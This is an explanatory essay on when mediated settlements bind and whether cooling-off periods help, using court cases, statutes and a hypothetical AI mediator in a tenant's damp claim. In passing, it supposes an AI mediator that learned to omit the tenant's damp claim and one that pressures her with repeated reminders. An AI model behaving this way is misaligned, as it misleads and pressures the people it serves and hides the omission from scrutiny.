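Welsh used the Mijo case to predict how courts would treat mediators who pressure people to settle. Courts generally rejected claims that a judge had coerced a settlement unless the judge had made outright threats or imposed sanctions, and she expected them to be no more sympathetic to people who blamed a mediator. This is partly why she proposed a compulsory three-day cooling-off period. Reilly argues in *The Unfulfilled Promise of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* that court-connected mediation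 should protect people from pressure better than private mediation does.

Judges have good reason to be strict, because if regret were enough to cancel a settlement, the property company would have little reason to pay $900 for one. As Fleming put it, "There are second thoughts to every bargain". His examples were a woman who regrets an impulsively bought dress and a man whose desert land fails to become the next Palm Springs, neither of whom can undo the sale.

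### How often people go to court over a mediated settlement

According to a 2023 presentation for the American Inns of Court, an association of lawyers and judges, 590 American decisions from 1993 mention mediation, compared with 6,033 from a year nearly three decades later. The judge rules on a disputed point about mediation in roughly 15% to 20% of such decisions, which would now be about 900 to 1,200 a year.

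Nearly half of the court opinions on mediation from 1999 to 2003 dealt with enforcing a settlement. Parties often raised the traditional contract defences but rarely won with them, and they based such a defence on the mediator's conduct only 17 times. From 2013 to 2017, courts enforced mediated settlements at an average rate of 68%, and parties raised duress and fraud less often than before. Pressure was not necessarily the reason the other settlements failed, since procedural and jurisdictional objections had become more common. These counts also miss many cases because trial courts handle most such disputes, usually without a reported opinion, according to Mitchell Hamline School of Law's *Mediation Case Law Data*.

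For the tenant, even a good chance of winning might not be worth the trouble. Suppose, generously, that she had a 32% chance of getting the settlement set aside. Success would gain her $320 on average, so the attempt is worth

$$0.32 \times (1220 - 900) \approx \$102$$

before she pays anyone. A lawyer could easily charge more than that just to read the file. If the damp turned out to be very expensive, the attempt would be worth more, but she would still be risking legal fees on a case that she would probably lose.

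### Confidentiality and proof of pressure

Mediation confidentiality lets people make offers and admissions without having them repeated at trial. As a result, a judge can usually see the signed agreement but often cannot hear about the conversation that led to it. The company could show the judge the tenant's signature, but the law could stop the tenant from describing how the mediator kept bringing up the offer.

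In *FDIC v. White* (1999), a couple tried to get out of a settlement they had signed after a mediation. Magistrate Judge Kaplan of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused to read a blanket privilege into the federal statute on court mediation, because it would "effectively bar" defences such as fraud and duress. Kaplan still enforced the settlement.

California's law was more protective. California Lawyer (2000), a legal magazine, described the state's exclusion of mediation evidence as categorical and reported a "shock wave" among mediators when Brazil made Herman testify. Olam had waived her protection for what was said in the mediation, and the lender had waived part of its own. Brazil first heard Herman under seal, then unsealed the testimony after deciding he could not do justice without it. Everyone else in the mediation had a stake in the outcome. California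 lawyers have also used the state's confidentiality law to protect themselves from malpractice claims over advice they gave during mediation.

About a dozen American states have adopted the Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that sometimes lets a party use mediation communications to contest the resulting contract. A judge must first find, after a private hearing, that the evidence is not available elsewhere and that the need for it substantially outweighs the interest in confidentiality. Even then, nobody can force the mediator to testify.

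That leaves the party's own lawyer as an awkward witness. In a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a party named McClain said that the mediator's remarks and his own lawyer's role had coerced him into signing. The two sides then argued over whether the lawyer could testify and, if he did, whether he would have to stop representing McClain.

### A complete transcript

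With an AI mediator, the tenant would not have to rely on anyone's memory, because a text session can leave a complete record. The server might show that she opened the release at 10:58 and signed it at 10:59. The court would not need to hear two days of conflicting testimony, as it did in Olam.

But the tenant may not be able to obtain or use the record. If the law treats the session as a mediation, the transcript is confidential, just as a spoken conversation would be. Under the Uniform Mediation Act, a judge might agree to read it in private. It is less clear whether the rule that protects mediators from testifying would also protect the company that stores the log. That company may also hold the AI's instructions and its private chat with the other side. It may delete all of these records on a routine schedule, which could leave the tenant with only what is still on her phone.

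The transcript could also hurt her case, as Herman's testimony hurt Olam's. It may show a courteous mediator, a clear offer and a click to accept. If the AI had learned not to mention the damp, that omission would show none of Fleming's seven signs, because they describe pressure.

### Whether software can be a mediator

The Uniform Mediation Act defines a mediator as an individual who conducts a mediation, which seems to exclude software. *The Irony of Mediator as Problem Maker* (Tetunic, 2017) quotes Florida's definition, "a neutral third party called a mediator", which leaves more room to argue that software qualifies. Where a human supervises the AI, as mediation providers can with Adri, a court might treat the human as the mediator and apply the usual rules.

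If nobody supervises the session, it may not legally be a mediation. The tenant could then more easily use the transcript as evidence of pressure. If the original dispute went to trial, the company could also try to use the transcript against her, including a private message in which she told the AI she would take $500. The ordinary rule against using settlement offers to prove what a claim is worth would give her some protection, though less than a mediation privilege would.

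Under the Singapore Convention, a court may refuse to enforce an international settlement if the mediator seriously breached the applicable standards and the party resisting enforcement would not have settled otherwise. That party does not have to show that the other side was involved, which avoids the difficulty Brazil raised. But someone would have to decide which standards apply to software. Professional bodies wrote their standards for human mediators, and a platform might claim that only its own, weaker rules apply. Sidley's *The Rationale Behind the Singapore Convention* (2019) noted that some of the Convention's grounds for refusal leave room for interpretation. Like the UNCITRAL rules, the Convention excludes consumer disputes, so it would probably not help the tenant. It also excludes employment, family and inheritance disputes, according to the law firm Mintz (2019).

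An operator could solve some of these problems in its terms of service. It could give each party a copy of their own conversation, keep the full record for as long as either side can sue, and have both agree in advance that a judge may read it if one of them contests the settlement. The company is more likely to agree to this before the session than afterwards, when it already has a signed release.

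## When are terms reached in mediation still not binding?

It is much easier to stop a deal from becoming binding than to undo it later. If the tenant has only agreed in principle to take $900, she can get out by declining to sign, without having to prove duress or undue influence. But she can do this only if her agreement in principle was not already a contract, and the two sides may disagree about whether it was.

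A clearly worded memorandum of understanding avoids argument over whether its terms are binding. Lawyers often write that the terms are "subject to contract", meaning that neither party is bound until they complete a formal contract. The obligation usually arises when both parties sign a separate document, which in some cases a judge must also approve.

### Family mediation in England and Wales

Separating couples in England and Wales routinely use a memorandum in this way. The rules for their mediators are in the Family Mediation Council's *Code of Practice for Family Mediators* (2025), and the Family Mediation Council's *Code of Practice and Guidance* lists that version, from August 2025, as the current one. A couple dividing a house and a pension would go through roughly these steps:

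1. They agree in writing that neither will refer to their negotiations in court. Lawyers call such talks "without prejudice". Financial facts are an exception, because the couple must provide them openly so that either can use them in court later.
2. Each discloses everything relevant about their finances and can ask the other for documents. The mediator helps them work out what is missing but does not verify the figures.
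3. When they have agreed on proposals, the mediator writes the memorandum and an open financial statement. According to the law firm Anthony Collins, the couple can show the statement to the family court but not the memorandum.
4. The mediator must advise both of them to see their own lawyers before any final agreement, and warn them of the risks if they don't. They are free to ignore this.
5. They, or a lawyer acting for them, turn the proposals into a draft consent order, which is a court order that both sides accept. Both sign it, fill in a form about their finances and pay a £62 fee, according to the official guide *Money and property when you divorce or separate*.
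6. A judge reads the papers, usually without a hearing, and approves the order if it seems fair. The judge can't do this before the divorce has reached an intermediate stage called the conditional order, and the consent order takes effect only after the final one.

A wife who agrees to terms at the end of a long session therefore has several later chances to refuse them, and her position stays the same if she does nothing. The judge's check is limited because it relies mostly on forms the couple filled in. However, Saracens Solicitors' *Financial Consent Orders* notes that a judge with concerns can ask for more information or call a short hearing.

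The openness also carries a risk, because if the couple never apply for the order, neither can make the other keep to the deal. Clarke Willmott's *Is my settlement fair*, a guide from another law firm, warns that an agreement reached at mediation isn't legally binding and that the other person may not stick to it. A husband who has already arranged to buy a new flat with his share of the house could be left without the money to pay for it.

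An AI mediator could copy most of these steps, but not the judge's approval. A divorcing couple have to deal with the court anyway, whereas nobody would send a $2,400 tenancy dispute to a judge just to have the settlement approved. The operator would have to rely instead on a separate signature on a later day.

### An offer left open until noon

In *Brown v. Rice* (2007), a case in the England and Wales High Court, two sides left the same mediation with different ideas of what had happened. Jane Rice had sold a property to a Mrs Patel for £250,000 and then gone bankrupt. Her trustee in bankruptcy sued, claiming the price was too low. The two sides went to mediation five days before the trial and signed an agreement to mediate. Under clause 1.4 of that agreement, no settlement would be legally binding until it was in writing and signed by or for each party.

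After about 13 hours of mediation, the parties had not settled. The trustee's representative, Stephen Evans, had offered to accept £60,000 within 14 days. Mrs Patel's lawyers had gone home, but she and her husband stayed for one more conversation. The mediator then wrote down that the Patels "offer the same", except that they would pay £55,000 within 28 days, and that the offer was open until noon the next day. Mr Patel thought he had said only that they would consider paying that much, once he had asked family and friends whether they could raise the money. Just before noon, the trustee's solicitor faxed a letter accepting the offer.

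The judge believed that Mr Patel was honest about what he had in mind. But an offer depends on what a reasonable listener would conclude from someone's words and conduct, and by that test the Patels had proposed to pay £55,000. They were still not bound. Their proposal was incomplete because it left out how the lawsuit would formally end. Clause 1.4 had also made everything subject to contract, so no reasonable person would have thought that Mrs Patel intended to be bound that night.

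The trustee's side argued that a noon deadline was pointless if accepting the offer before noon had no effect. The judge disagreed, because a timely acceptance would still have produced terms for the parties to sign. He also said that offers left open after a session remain part of the mediation, so a clause like 1.4 still covers them. If the tenant's AI mediator used such a clause and the company left its $900 offer open until Friday, she could type "fine, I'll take it" on Thursday without being bound.

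The judge pointed out that parties can agree to change or waive a clause like this, and that a party's own behaviour can prevent that party from relying on it. To decide whether any of this has happened, a court may look at what the parties said in the mediation, even though the talks were without prejudice.

Mr Patel's misunderstanding should be easy to prevent in a text chat. When a party writes "we could maybe do 55", the AI mediator can ask whether that is an offer or something they want to think about, and pass it on only after they answer.

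### The missing sentence in Minnesota

Minnesota puts the burden on whoever wants a mediated agreement to be binding. In *Haghighi v. Russian-American Broadcasting Co* (Minnesota Supreme Court, 1998), radio distributor Ali Haghighi had fallen out with the company that supplied his Russian-language programmes. The two sides, each with a lawyer, mediated for the whole of 14 February 1996. Because the company's representative had a plane to catch, the lawyers wrote out 14 terms by hand on three pages. They initialled every term, and both clients signed every page.

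The document lacked a statement that it was binding, which the state's Civil Mediation Act required. The Act also required the settlement to record that the parties had received three written warnings: the mediator has no duty to protect their interests or inform them of their rights, signing may harm those rights, and anyone unsure of their rights should consult a lawyer first. Haghighi and the company had read these requirements that day in their agreement to mediate.

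A federal trial judge enforced the three pages anyway, after finding that both sides had intended to be bound. During the appeal, the Minnesota Supreme Court was asked to interpret the statute and held that the missing sentence made the document unenforceable, even between parties with lawyers. Haghighi argued that the legislature only wanted to protect people without lawyers. The court thought it just as likely that the legislature wanted people to negotiate freely, without worrying that anything they wrote down could be used against them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit then reversed the trial judge in *Haghighi v. Russian-American Broadcasting Co* (1999), finding no evidence that the company had deliberately given up the statute's protection.

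The strict rule made it predictable whether a settlement would bind, but it also let a party out of a deal it had meant to make. Minnesota added an alternative the next year. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 1999 Supplement* (1999), a settlement can also bind if the parties "were otherwise advised" of the conditions. That wording is still in the current act, printed in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Chapter 572. Arbitration; Mediation*. Since the agreement to mediate had advised Haghighi and the company of those conditions, their three-page settlement might well be binding today.

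The amendment weakens the rule's protection for people using an app. An operator could put the warnings in its terms of service, which the tenant might accept unread a week before the session, and then argue that she had been "otherwise advised". A court might reject this argument, but showing the warnings alongside the settlement terms is safer.

It's also unclear whether the act would cover an AI mediator. It defines a mediator as a "third party", which might include software, but it applies to disputes identified in a written agreement that the mediator must sign along with the parties. If the act doesn't apply, the tenant can't rely on the missing sentence, and ordinary contract law decides whether she has settled. An operator could probably avoid the problem by having both parties agree to follow the act. In Haghighi's case, the federal appeal court relied partly on such a promise when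 it rejected his argument that a defect in the paperwork meant the act didn't apply.

### Texas divorces

Under the Texas Family Code's *Mediation Procedures*, a mediated divorce settlement is binding if it prominently states that it cannot be revoked, both spouses sign it, and any of their lawyers who are present also sign. Either spouse is then entitled to a judgment on those terms.

Charles and Meredith Highsmith met these requirements in February 2015 without lawyers and before either had filed for divorce. Their agreement gave him the family home and the right to decide where their two children would mainly live, and she would pay no child support. It included a statement in underlined capitals that neither could revoke it. In May a judge approved it at a hearing Meredith didn't know about, and she then tried to revoke it.

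In *Highsmith v. Highsmith* (2019), the Supreme Court of Texas held that a couple's mediated agreement met the statute even though they had signed it before there was any lawsuit. The court still sent the case back because the wife should have had notice of the hearing. When an agreement meets the statute, a judge doesn't have to decide whether the division of property is "just and right", and may not hold a separate inquiry into what is best for the children. The court left open whether fraud, duress or coercion could defeat such an agreement.

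The Texas Family Code's *Alternate Dispute Resolution Procedures* lets a judge refuse a mediated agreement that is not in the child's best interest if family violence impaired a parent's ability to make decisions, or if the agreement would give certain abusers access to the child. In *In re Stephanie Lee*, an earlier custody case, the court held that a judge can't refuse an agreement based on a best-interest inquiry alone, though four justices dissented.

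Parents who have agreed about their children can benefit from knowing that neither can reopen the dispute. The required statement also gives each of them a clear last warning that they can't withdraw from the agreement, but it doesn't explain what they are giving up. Software could print the same statement in capitals under terms that the parties first saw a minute earlier.

This rule would not apply to the tenant's dispute even in Texas. Outside family law, a mediated settlement there is enforceable as a contract, according to Disputing's *Are Mediated Settlement Agreements Enforceable*.

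### What a click does

Under American law, as under the UNCITRAL rules, whether a click counts as a signature depends on what the person meant by it. The main federal statute, as published by GovInfo, covers any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". Most states have a similar law. FindLaw's *E-Signature Laws Click Into Action* explains that under both federal and state laws, a court may not reject a signature solely because it is electronic.

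Very little can be enough to make a settlement binding. In a case summarised in LexPlug's *Williamson v. Bank of New York Mellon Case Brief*, a federal court in Texas enforced a settlement that the parties had made by email. It accepted typed names as signatures, and even the signature blocks that email programs add automatically. A tenant who presses a button marked "Agree" under a release has done more to sign than those parties did.

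The company would still have to prove that she pressed it herself. Hunton's *Employee E-Signatures in Arbitration Agreements Under Scrutiny* describes a Texas appeal in which an employer had not shown that its security procedures tied an electronic signature to a particular worker. The court sent the case back for a hearing on whether he had signed. If a tenant logged in on her own phone, that would probably not be hard to prove.

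The federal *ESIGN Commerce Act* (GovInfo, 2020) overrides rules that a contract must be on paper or signed by hand, but not rules about what the contract must contain. A click therefore can't replace Minnesota's warnings or the Texas statement about revocation. These laws also have exceptions, so a click might not satisfy the Texas divorce rule even with the statement on the screen.

| Rule that applies | Effect of clicking "Agree" under a set of terms |
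|---|---|
| Family mediation in England and Wales | Not binding until both sign a consent order, a judge approves it and the divorce is final |
| Agreement to mediate that requires a signed document, as in *Brown v Rice* | Binding only if the click counts as a signature on the written terms and the other side signs too |
| Minnesota's Civil Mediation Act | Binding if the terms state that they bind and record the warnings, and possibly if the party received the warnings elsewhere |
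| Texas family law | Binding if the screen states prominently that nobody can revoke the agreement and the click is a valid signature |
| Ordinary contract law | Probably binding if a reasonable person would think that the party meant to settle |

The rule in the last row probably governs most small disputes, including the tenant's, and it protects her least. Unless the operator writes a different rule into its own terms, whether the agreement binds her depends on what a judge later decides that clicking one button meant.

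### When "not binding" fails

As Donna Olam's case showed, a document called a memorandum can still be binding. Coben's *Chesney v. Hypertension Diagnostics, Inc* describes another example, from Minnesota in 2006. The parties signed a "memorandum agreement" in mediation but never completed the fuller document they had planned. An appeal court still held them to the memorandum because it included the state's warnings and specified that the settlement didn't depend on the later document.

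Even when the wording says that terms are not yet binding, the parties' conduct can also suggest otherwise. If the company pays the $900 and the tenant spends it, she will find it hard to argue that neither of them thought they had a deal. The AI mediator's own messages could also weaken the wording. If it tells the parties that the terms are only a draft and then displays "Congratulations, you have settled your dispute!", the first message is less convincing.

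Terms with no legal force may still be hard to move away from. An earlier number can pull later offers towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The Patels' proposal seems to be an example, since the mediator's note kept the trustee's whole draft and changed only the amount and the date. But the two sides may already have been close by then, and we can't tell from one negotiation what the Patels would have proposed without the draft.

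People may also feel committed to something they have said, even when they know they can change their minds. Haghighi and the broadcasting company behaved as if their handwritten terms bound them, according to the federal appeal court. But they may have believed they were legally bound, and they also spent several months negotiating alternatives. In *Brown v Rice*, the pressure came from the other side. When Mr Patel said on the phone that there was no deal, Evans thought he was going back on his word. Evans tried to push him into settling, using what the judge called "forceful" and "inappropriate" language, but Mr Patel didn't give way.

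These cases make both effects plausible, but they are weak evidence of how common or strong the effects are. An operator could measure anchoring by sending half the parties, between sessions, a memorandum with the figure in it, sending the other half a list of the issues still to settle, and comparing the final amounts. If the two groups' amounts differed, the memorandum would be influencing the price even though it bound nobody.

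### Wording for draft terms

An AI mediator could show the following sample notice with its draft terms. The notice is based on the tenant's case, and a lawyer should adapt it before anyone uses it.

1. *"These are draft terms. They are subject to contract, and neither of you is bound by them."* The tenant may not know the phrase "subject to contract", but a judge will. The plain words next to it tell her what it means.

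2. *"The button below saves this draft. It is not a signature, and pressing it does not give up any claim."* Since electronic signature law depends on intent, the notice should leave no doubt about what pressing the button means. The button itself should read "Save draft", because "Agree" could support either side's story.

3. *"You will be bound only if you both sign a separate document headed 'Binding settlement agreement'. It will be available from 9 a.m. on Wednesday."* This creates the later formal act. The software should enforce the delay by keeping the signing page closed until then, so that nobody can talk the tenant into skipping it at midnight.

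4. *"Nothing you say, write or do before you both sign will make the draft terms binding."* This covers the casual "fine, I'll take it" on Thursday. It can't rule out every argument about waiver, so the operator should also stop the AI from announcing a settlement early and should not process any payment before signature.

5. *"The company will keep its $900 offer open until 5 p.m. on Friday. In return, you will not start a court case before then. These two promises are separate from the draft terms and bind you both now."* Without this, the company could withdraw the offer while the tenant was looking for advice. Contract law often doesn't enforce a promise to keep an offer open unless the other side gives something in exchange, which is why she makes a small promise too. Both sides must actually sign this part, and the operator should leave out her promise if her deadline for suing is close.

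6. *"This AI mediator does not represent you and has no duty to protect your interests or tell you your legal rights. Signing a settlement may harm those rights. If you are unsure of them, speak to a lawyer before you sign."* These are Minnesota's warnings in simpler language. They should appear again in the binding document, where the tenant will see them just before her decision counts.

7. *"You can ask to change any term, or refuse them all, without giving a reason. If you do nothing, this draft expires at 5 p.m. on Friday and you keep your claims."* The permission to change her mind is there for a tenant who feels that saying yes on Monday committed her. The expiry date protects her if she never opens the app again.

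## What does a cooling-off period add, and when does it do harm?

The sample notice keeps the tenant's signing page closed until Wednesday morning, which gives her a reflection period. The operator could instead let her sign on Monday night and cancel within three days, which would be a revocation period. Either one gives her time to call a housing lawyer or ask someone to look at the damp. If she never gets round to it, the revocation period leaves her bound by what she signed on Monday, while under the reflection period she isn't bound until she signs.

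### If the tenant does nothing

A tenant who forgets about the offer keeps her claim over damp under the reflection period but loses it under the revocation period. This seems to favour reflection, although a tenant who forgets during a reflection period can also miss out on a good settlement.

Suppose two tenants get the same $900 offer for a claim worth $720 on average, as in the earlier example, and neither looks at the offer again. One has no damp, so settling leaves her $180 better off than pursuing the claim. The other also has a damp claim worth $500, so settling leaves her $320 worse off.

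| | Reflection period | Revocation period |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant without damp | Misses a settlement that was $180 better for her | Gets the settlement |
| Tenant with damp | Keeps claims worth $1,220 | Gets $900 and is $320 worse off |

If a share *s* of tenants have a damp claim, and both kinds are equally forgetful, the reflection period does less damage when

$$320s > 180(1-s), \quad \text{or} \quad s > 0.36$$

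In this example, reflection is the better rule if more than about a third of the offers are bad for the person receiving them. An operator won't know that share, but letting a good offer lapse is easier to repair than letting a bad settlement stand. A tenant who loses a good offer can ask the company to renew it or carry on with her claim, but undoing a bad settlement requires persuading a judge to set it aside. That is a reason to prefer reflection even if the share of bad offers is somewhat below a third.

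The company has a fair reason to prefer a revocation period, because it would know by Friday morning whether the dispute is over. A reflection period requires the tenant to come back, and some settlements that both sides wanted will fail because she didn't open an email. Reminders would help, but an AI mediator that sends six of them is pressuring her again.

A law can also require time both before and after signing. Welsh, describing American federal law in 2001, wrote that older workers had at least 21 days to consider giving up an age-discrimination claim and another 7 days after signing to revoke. For waivers in settlement agreements, the law required only a "reasonable period" to consider. A judge can apply that phrase as written, but an operator has to turn it into a number of days before the software can use it.

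### Waiting periods for mediated settlements

Legislatures have often attached cooling-off periods to mediation over debts and insurance claims, where one side settles such disputes routinely and the other may do it only once. They wrote these laws with human mediators in mind, and an AI service might fall outside them.

Minnesota has two such periods. In ordinary mediation between a debtor and a creditor, a settlement isn't binding until 72 hours after both have signed, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, and either side can withdraw before then. The second period, for farmers, applies when a farmer agrees to let a lender enforce a debt against farm property earlier than the law would otherwise allow. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Mandatory Mediation Proceedings* (2025), either party can rescind that agreement within five business days. Another clause in the same section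 mentions only the farmer's right and counts five days, not business days, so a farmer who wants to rescind is safer doing so within five calendar days.

California gives only the policyholder the right to rescind a mediated agreement. After mediation over an earthquake claim, she has three business days to do so under the state's insurance code (FindLaw, 2025). The California Department of Insurance's *Residential Property Earthquake Claims Mediation Program* (2023) requires her to tell the mediator if she changes her mind. Drivers have the same three days under the department's *Automobile Claims Mediation Program*.

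New Zealand's *Farm Debt Mediation Act 2019* requires a lender to go through mediation before it can enforce a debt against a farm. If the lender and farmer reach an agreement, the farmer can cancel it in writing within ten working days of signing, and the law then treats it as if it had never existed, according to the law firm Dentons' guide *Farm Debt Mediation in New Zealand*. The farmer needs no particular grounds, and the lender can't enforce the agreement during that period, according to another firm's guide, Chapman Tripp's *Farm debt mediation regime in force*. Farm debt laws in New South Wales (1994) and Tasmania also provide for a cooling-off period.

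| Settlement | Time to withdraw | Who may withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, debtor and creditor | 72 hours after both sign | Either side |
| Minnesota, farmer's consent to early enforcement | Five business days after both sign | Farmer or lender |
| California, earthquake and car insurance | Three business days | Policyholder |
| New Zealand, farm debt | Ten working days after signing | Farmer |
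| Tasmania, farm debt | Until 5 p.m. on the tenth business day after the farmer receives notice of the right | Farmer |
| United States, waiver of age-discrimination claims (as Welsh described it in 2001) | 7 days after signing, with at least 21 days to consider beforehand | Worker |
| Florida, family mediation | None, since the state's supreme court removed a ten-day review by lawyers | Nobody |

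How a statute counts the days can matter as much as the number of days. If the tenant signed at 11 p.m. on a Friday, 72 hours would run out at 11 p.m. on Monday, leaving one working day to find a lawyer. Three business days would give her until Wednesday. Under the *Cooling off period statement* from Tasmania's Department of State Growth, if the mediation agreement leaves out the statement of the farmer's rights, the lender has to serve it separately. The cooling-off period then starts when the farmer receives it, so a lender that forgets the statement has to wait longer.

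These laws also differ on whether having a lawyer can remove the cooling-off period. Minnesota's 72 hours apply whether or not the parties have lawyers, and the statute has no provision for waiving them. In California, the settlement binds the policyholder immediately if her lawyer attends the mediation and signs. The notice scheduling a California mediation must mention the three-day period, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code* (2025), so the policyholder can learn about it before anyone makes her an offer.

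Another part of the California law might help the tenant more than the three days would. A settlement of an earthquake claim generally releases only the issues that the mediator addressed and does not affect the policyholder's existing rights over undetected damage. In some of these mediations, the parties can agree to a wider release, but only after the mediator discloses and fully explains its legal effect. Under a similar rule, the tenant would probably keep her damp claim, which nobody had discussed, even if she signed on Monday and never reconsidered.

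California also pauses the policyholder's deadline to sue during the mediation and, if the parties settle, until the three-day cooling-off period ends. If she rescinds, nobody can use the cancelled agreement as evidence unless all parties agree. A private AI service couldn't rely on either protection unless a law covered the service or the parties put similar terms in a binding agreement before they started.

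### Welsh's three days

Welsh proposed a three-day cooling-off period that parties could not waive. It would apply to all court-connected mediation and cover both oral and written agreements. She was writing mainly about non-family civil cases, such as personal injury, contract and employment disputes.

She reached the idea after considering five other ways to protect people from pressure. She thought clearer definitions, public education and better training for mediators would do some good but could not control what a mediator did during a session. She also considered requiring a party to give only some initial evidence of coercion, after which the mediator would have to prove that the agreement was voluntary. Fewer people might then want to be mediators, more settlements would end in litigation, and the talks would be hard to keep confidential. A rule against undue influence by mediators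 had similar problems, and she doubted that judges would apply it any differently from a rule against coercion.

A cooling-off period avoids most of this because nobody has to prove anything. Donna Olam called the judge's chambers within hours of signing, and under Welsh's rule she could have withdrawn with a short notice. But the lender would then have lost the settlement five days before the trial, even though the judge found that Olam had understood it.

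Welsh's second argument was that a mediator gains less by forcing people into an agreement they can leave without penalty, and has more reason to work out terms they will still want when the cooling-off period ends. She illustrated this with *Allen v. Leal*, in which grieving parents mediated with the police and a city after the death of a young man, and later said that the mediator had coerced them. In what she described as pure speculation, she suggested that with a cooling-off period the mediator might have asked everyone to help design the terms, assessed the legal case only on request, and paused if someone seemed to feel forced.

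A cooling-off period discourages mediators from pressuring people only if enough people use it to withdraw. A mediator who loses one pressured settlement in fifty has little reason to change her methods. The same is true of an AI mediator, and withdrawals can affect its methods only if its operator counts them when judging how well it works.

### Doorsteps, trials and experienced parties

Welsh borrowed the three days from the American rules on door-to-door sales. One court said that time to reconsider frees a buyer from "the hypnotic power of the pitchman in his home". One objection is that a salesman takes people by surprise, while parties to a mediation have usually planned for it, travelled to an office and brought a lawyer. Welsh replied that some mediators say they sell settlements. Courts also order many people to attend, often after telling them that mediation will empower them, which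 leaves them poorly prepared for hard selling.

The tenant's situation resembles a door-to-door sale more than most of the cases Welsh had in mind do. She is at home, it is late and she has no lawyer with her. But she opened the app herself, and she can close it more easily than she could get a salesman to leave. The comparison is therefore stronger when an AI mediator contacts people first, or when a landlord or employer expects them to use it.

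Trials pose a harder problem. If the parties settle the day before a trial and one of them withdraws two days later, the court has sent the jury home for nothing. Welsh suggested that the period perhaps should not apply when the parties settle less than three days before trial, tell the court immediately and the court takes the case off its calendar. This exception would remove the protection when people may be under the most pressure. The Mijos, the Hawaiian family whose case helped lead Welsh to propose the cooling-off period, settled in court on the Friday before their trial. If they had settled through mediation that day, the exception could have bound them immediately. A court could instead keep the trial date until the period ends, or postpone the trial by a few days. Small disputes like the tenant's usually have no trial date when AI mediation begins.

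Welsh was also willing to exempt experienced businesspeople who had been through court-connected mediation several times, had very able lawyers, had deliberately chosen a forceful mediator and wanted to be bound at once. That is hard to object to, but if only one side had to meet the description, a property company might qualify and the tenant would lose the cooling-off period.

Welsh took most seriously the objection that people would back out because of ordinary regret and settlement rates would fall. She answered that if self-determination is the fundamental principle of mediation, the benefits clearly outweigh this risk. That is a good answer to a court that wants to clear its calendar, but a weaker one to the other party, who also chose freely and loses the agreement when someone else withdraws. A cooling-off period can't separate people who gave in to pressure from people who simply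 changed their minds, so it releases both. Welsh expected the problem to be small, partly because of what she had heard from Florida.

### What Florida's ten days showed

Florida had a ten-day review for family mediation when Welsh wrote. She reported in a footnote that very few agreements seemed to have fallen through because of it. Her evidence, which she described as anecdotal, was an email from the director of the state's Dispute Resolution Center and the small number of reported appeals. She called for proper data.

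The Florida rule was also a poor test of her proposal, because it gave the ten days to lawyers. If a party's lawyer was absent when the couple reached agreement, the mediator had to mail the lawyer a copy within five days. The lawyer then had ten days to object in writing, and silence counted as approval. The rule gave no extra time to a wife without a lawyer. The Florida District Court of Appeal (2003) called one situation the rule covered, in which a lawyer leaves before the settlement is ready, "rarely-seen". Few agreements may have fallen through simply because few were open to objection.

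The state's highest court has since abolished the review. According to the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to the Florida Rules of Civil Procedure* (2012), a committee on dispute resolution asked for this mainly so that family mediation would match mediation in child-protection cases, which had no such period. A committee of family law specialists objected that some people go to mediation without their lawyer to save money but still want the lawyer to check the result. It added that child-protection cases differ for good reasons, since ten days can harm a child in crisis and the court appoints lawyers for parents who can't afford them. One of the state's trial circuits also filed comments opposing the change, according to Florida State University College of Law's *Docket SC11-1454*.

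The court sided with the first committee, which had pointed out that couples could still require a lawyer's review in their own agreement. The current rule, as printed in Divorce.law's *Fla. Fam. L. R. P. 12.740*, has no waiting period. An agreement becomes binding when someone files it with the court or, if it needs approval, when the judge approves it.

The freedom to add a review helps least when people don't know that they might need one. The operator of an AI mediator could easily reduce that problem by putting a review clause in every draft and leaving the parties to ask for its removal. For human mediation in the courts, Reilly similarly proposes telling the parties about cooling-off periods.

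California should have better figures than Florida. Its insurance code requires the mediation service to report settlements that policyholders reject during the three business days, along with the amounts claimed and agreed, according to FindLaw. These figures would show how often people withdraw, and whether those who accepted a small part of their claim withdraw more often. A low withdrawal rate, however, could mean either that people are content with their settlements or that three days usually pass before they learn anything new. Experiments that give people time to reconsider can help distinguish between these explanations.

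### When the stronger party uses the period

Welsh discussed people who withdraw because they regret a settlement. A party can also withdraw, or threaten to, because it expects to get better terms.

Suppose the tenant has no damp claim and both sides can cancel until Thursday night. On Monday, the company agrees to pay $900. On Thursday evening, it writes that it will now pay $750 or nothing. Her claim is worth $720 before costs, so on money alone she should still accept. By then she may also have promised the $900 to someone else. The cooling-off period has let the company bargain a second time, now knowing what she was willing to take.

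She could try the same thing and ask for $1,000. The company would compare that with the $720 it expects to lose on average plus its own legal fees, and it might well pay. So a mutual right favours whichever side can more easily go back to the dispute, which is usually the company if it has a legal department.

California and New Zealand deal with this by giving only one side the right to cancel, so the insurer or lender is bound while the other party decides. That seems fair when the bound side negotiates hundreds of these agreements and can take all the advice it wants before the mediation starts. The drawback is that the farmer gets a free option, meaning he can keep or cancel the deal depending on what happens next. If another buyer makes a better offer for some of his land on the eighth working day, he can cancel. A lender that expects this may offer a little less at the start. The option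 is worth more the longer it lasts, which is an argument for keeping one-sided periods short.

New Zealand's farmers also have a reason not to cancel lightly. A farmer who cancels still owes the debt, and the lender may apply for an enforcement certificate if mediation has failed. A tenant who cancels risks less, because she keeps her claims and the worst likely outcome is that the company refuses to offer $900 again.

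An operator can create a one-sided right without a statute. In the sample notice, the company promises to hold its offer open until Friday, and the tenant remains free to refuse. This gives her almost the same choice as a revocation period that only she can use. The difference is again that she isn't bound if she does nothing, whereas with a revocation period she would be.

In a dispute between two neighbours, it may be unclear who needs the protection. Both could have the right to withdraw, so that software doesn't have to guess, and any changed offer could start a new period. A neighbour who demands better terms an hour before the deadline would then have to wait again, and the other would have time to take advice on the new figure. An operator can also see patterns across cases that no single party can. A company that withdraws once and comes back offering $750 may have a good reason,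 but if it does so in forty cases out of a hundred, the operator should take away its right to withdraw.

### People who need the money now

A delay that protects one tenant can harm another. Suppose a tenant needs her $900 settlement on Tuesday for the deposit on a dry flat, and has to borrow the money until the company pays, at a fee of $15 per $100. The loan costs her $135, while waiting could save her $320 if it reveals that the settlement is too low. The delay is then worthwhile only if the chance of that discovery is above 135/320, or about 42%. For a worker with unpaid wages, or a family whose heating has failed, waiting could do much more harm.

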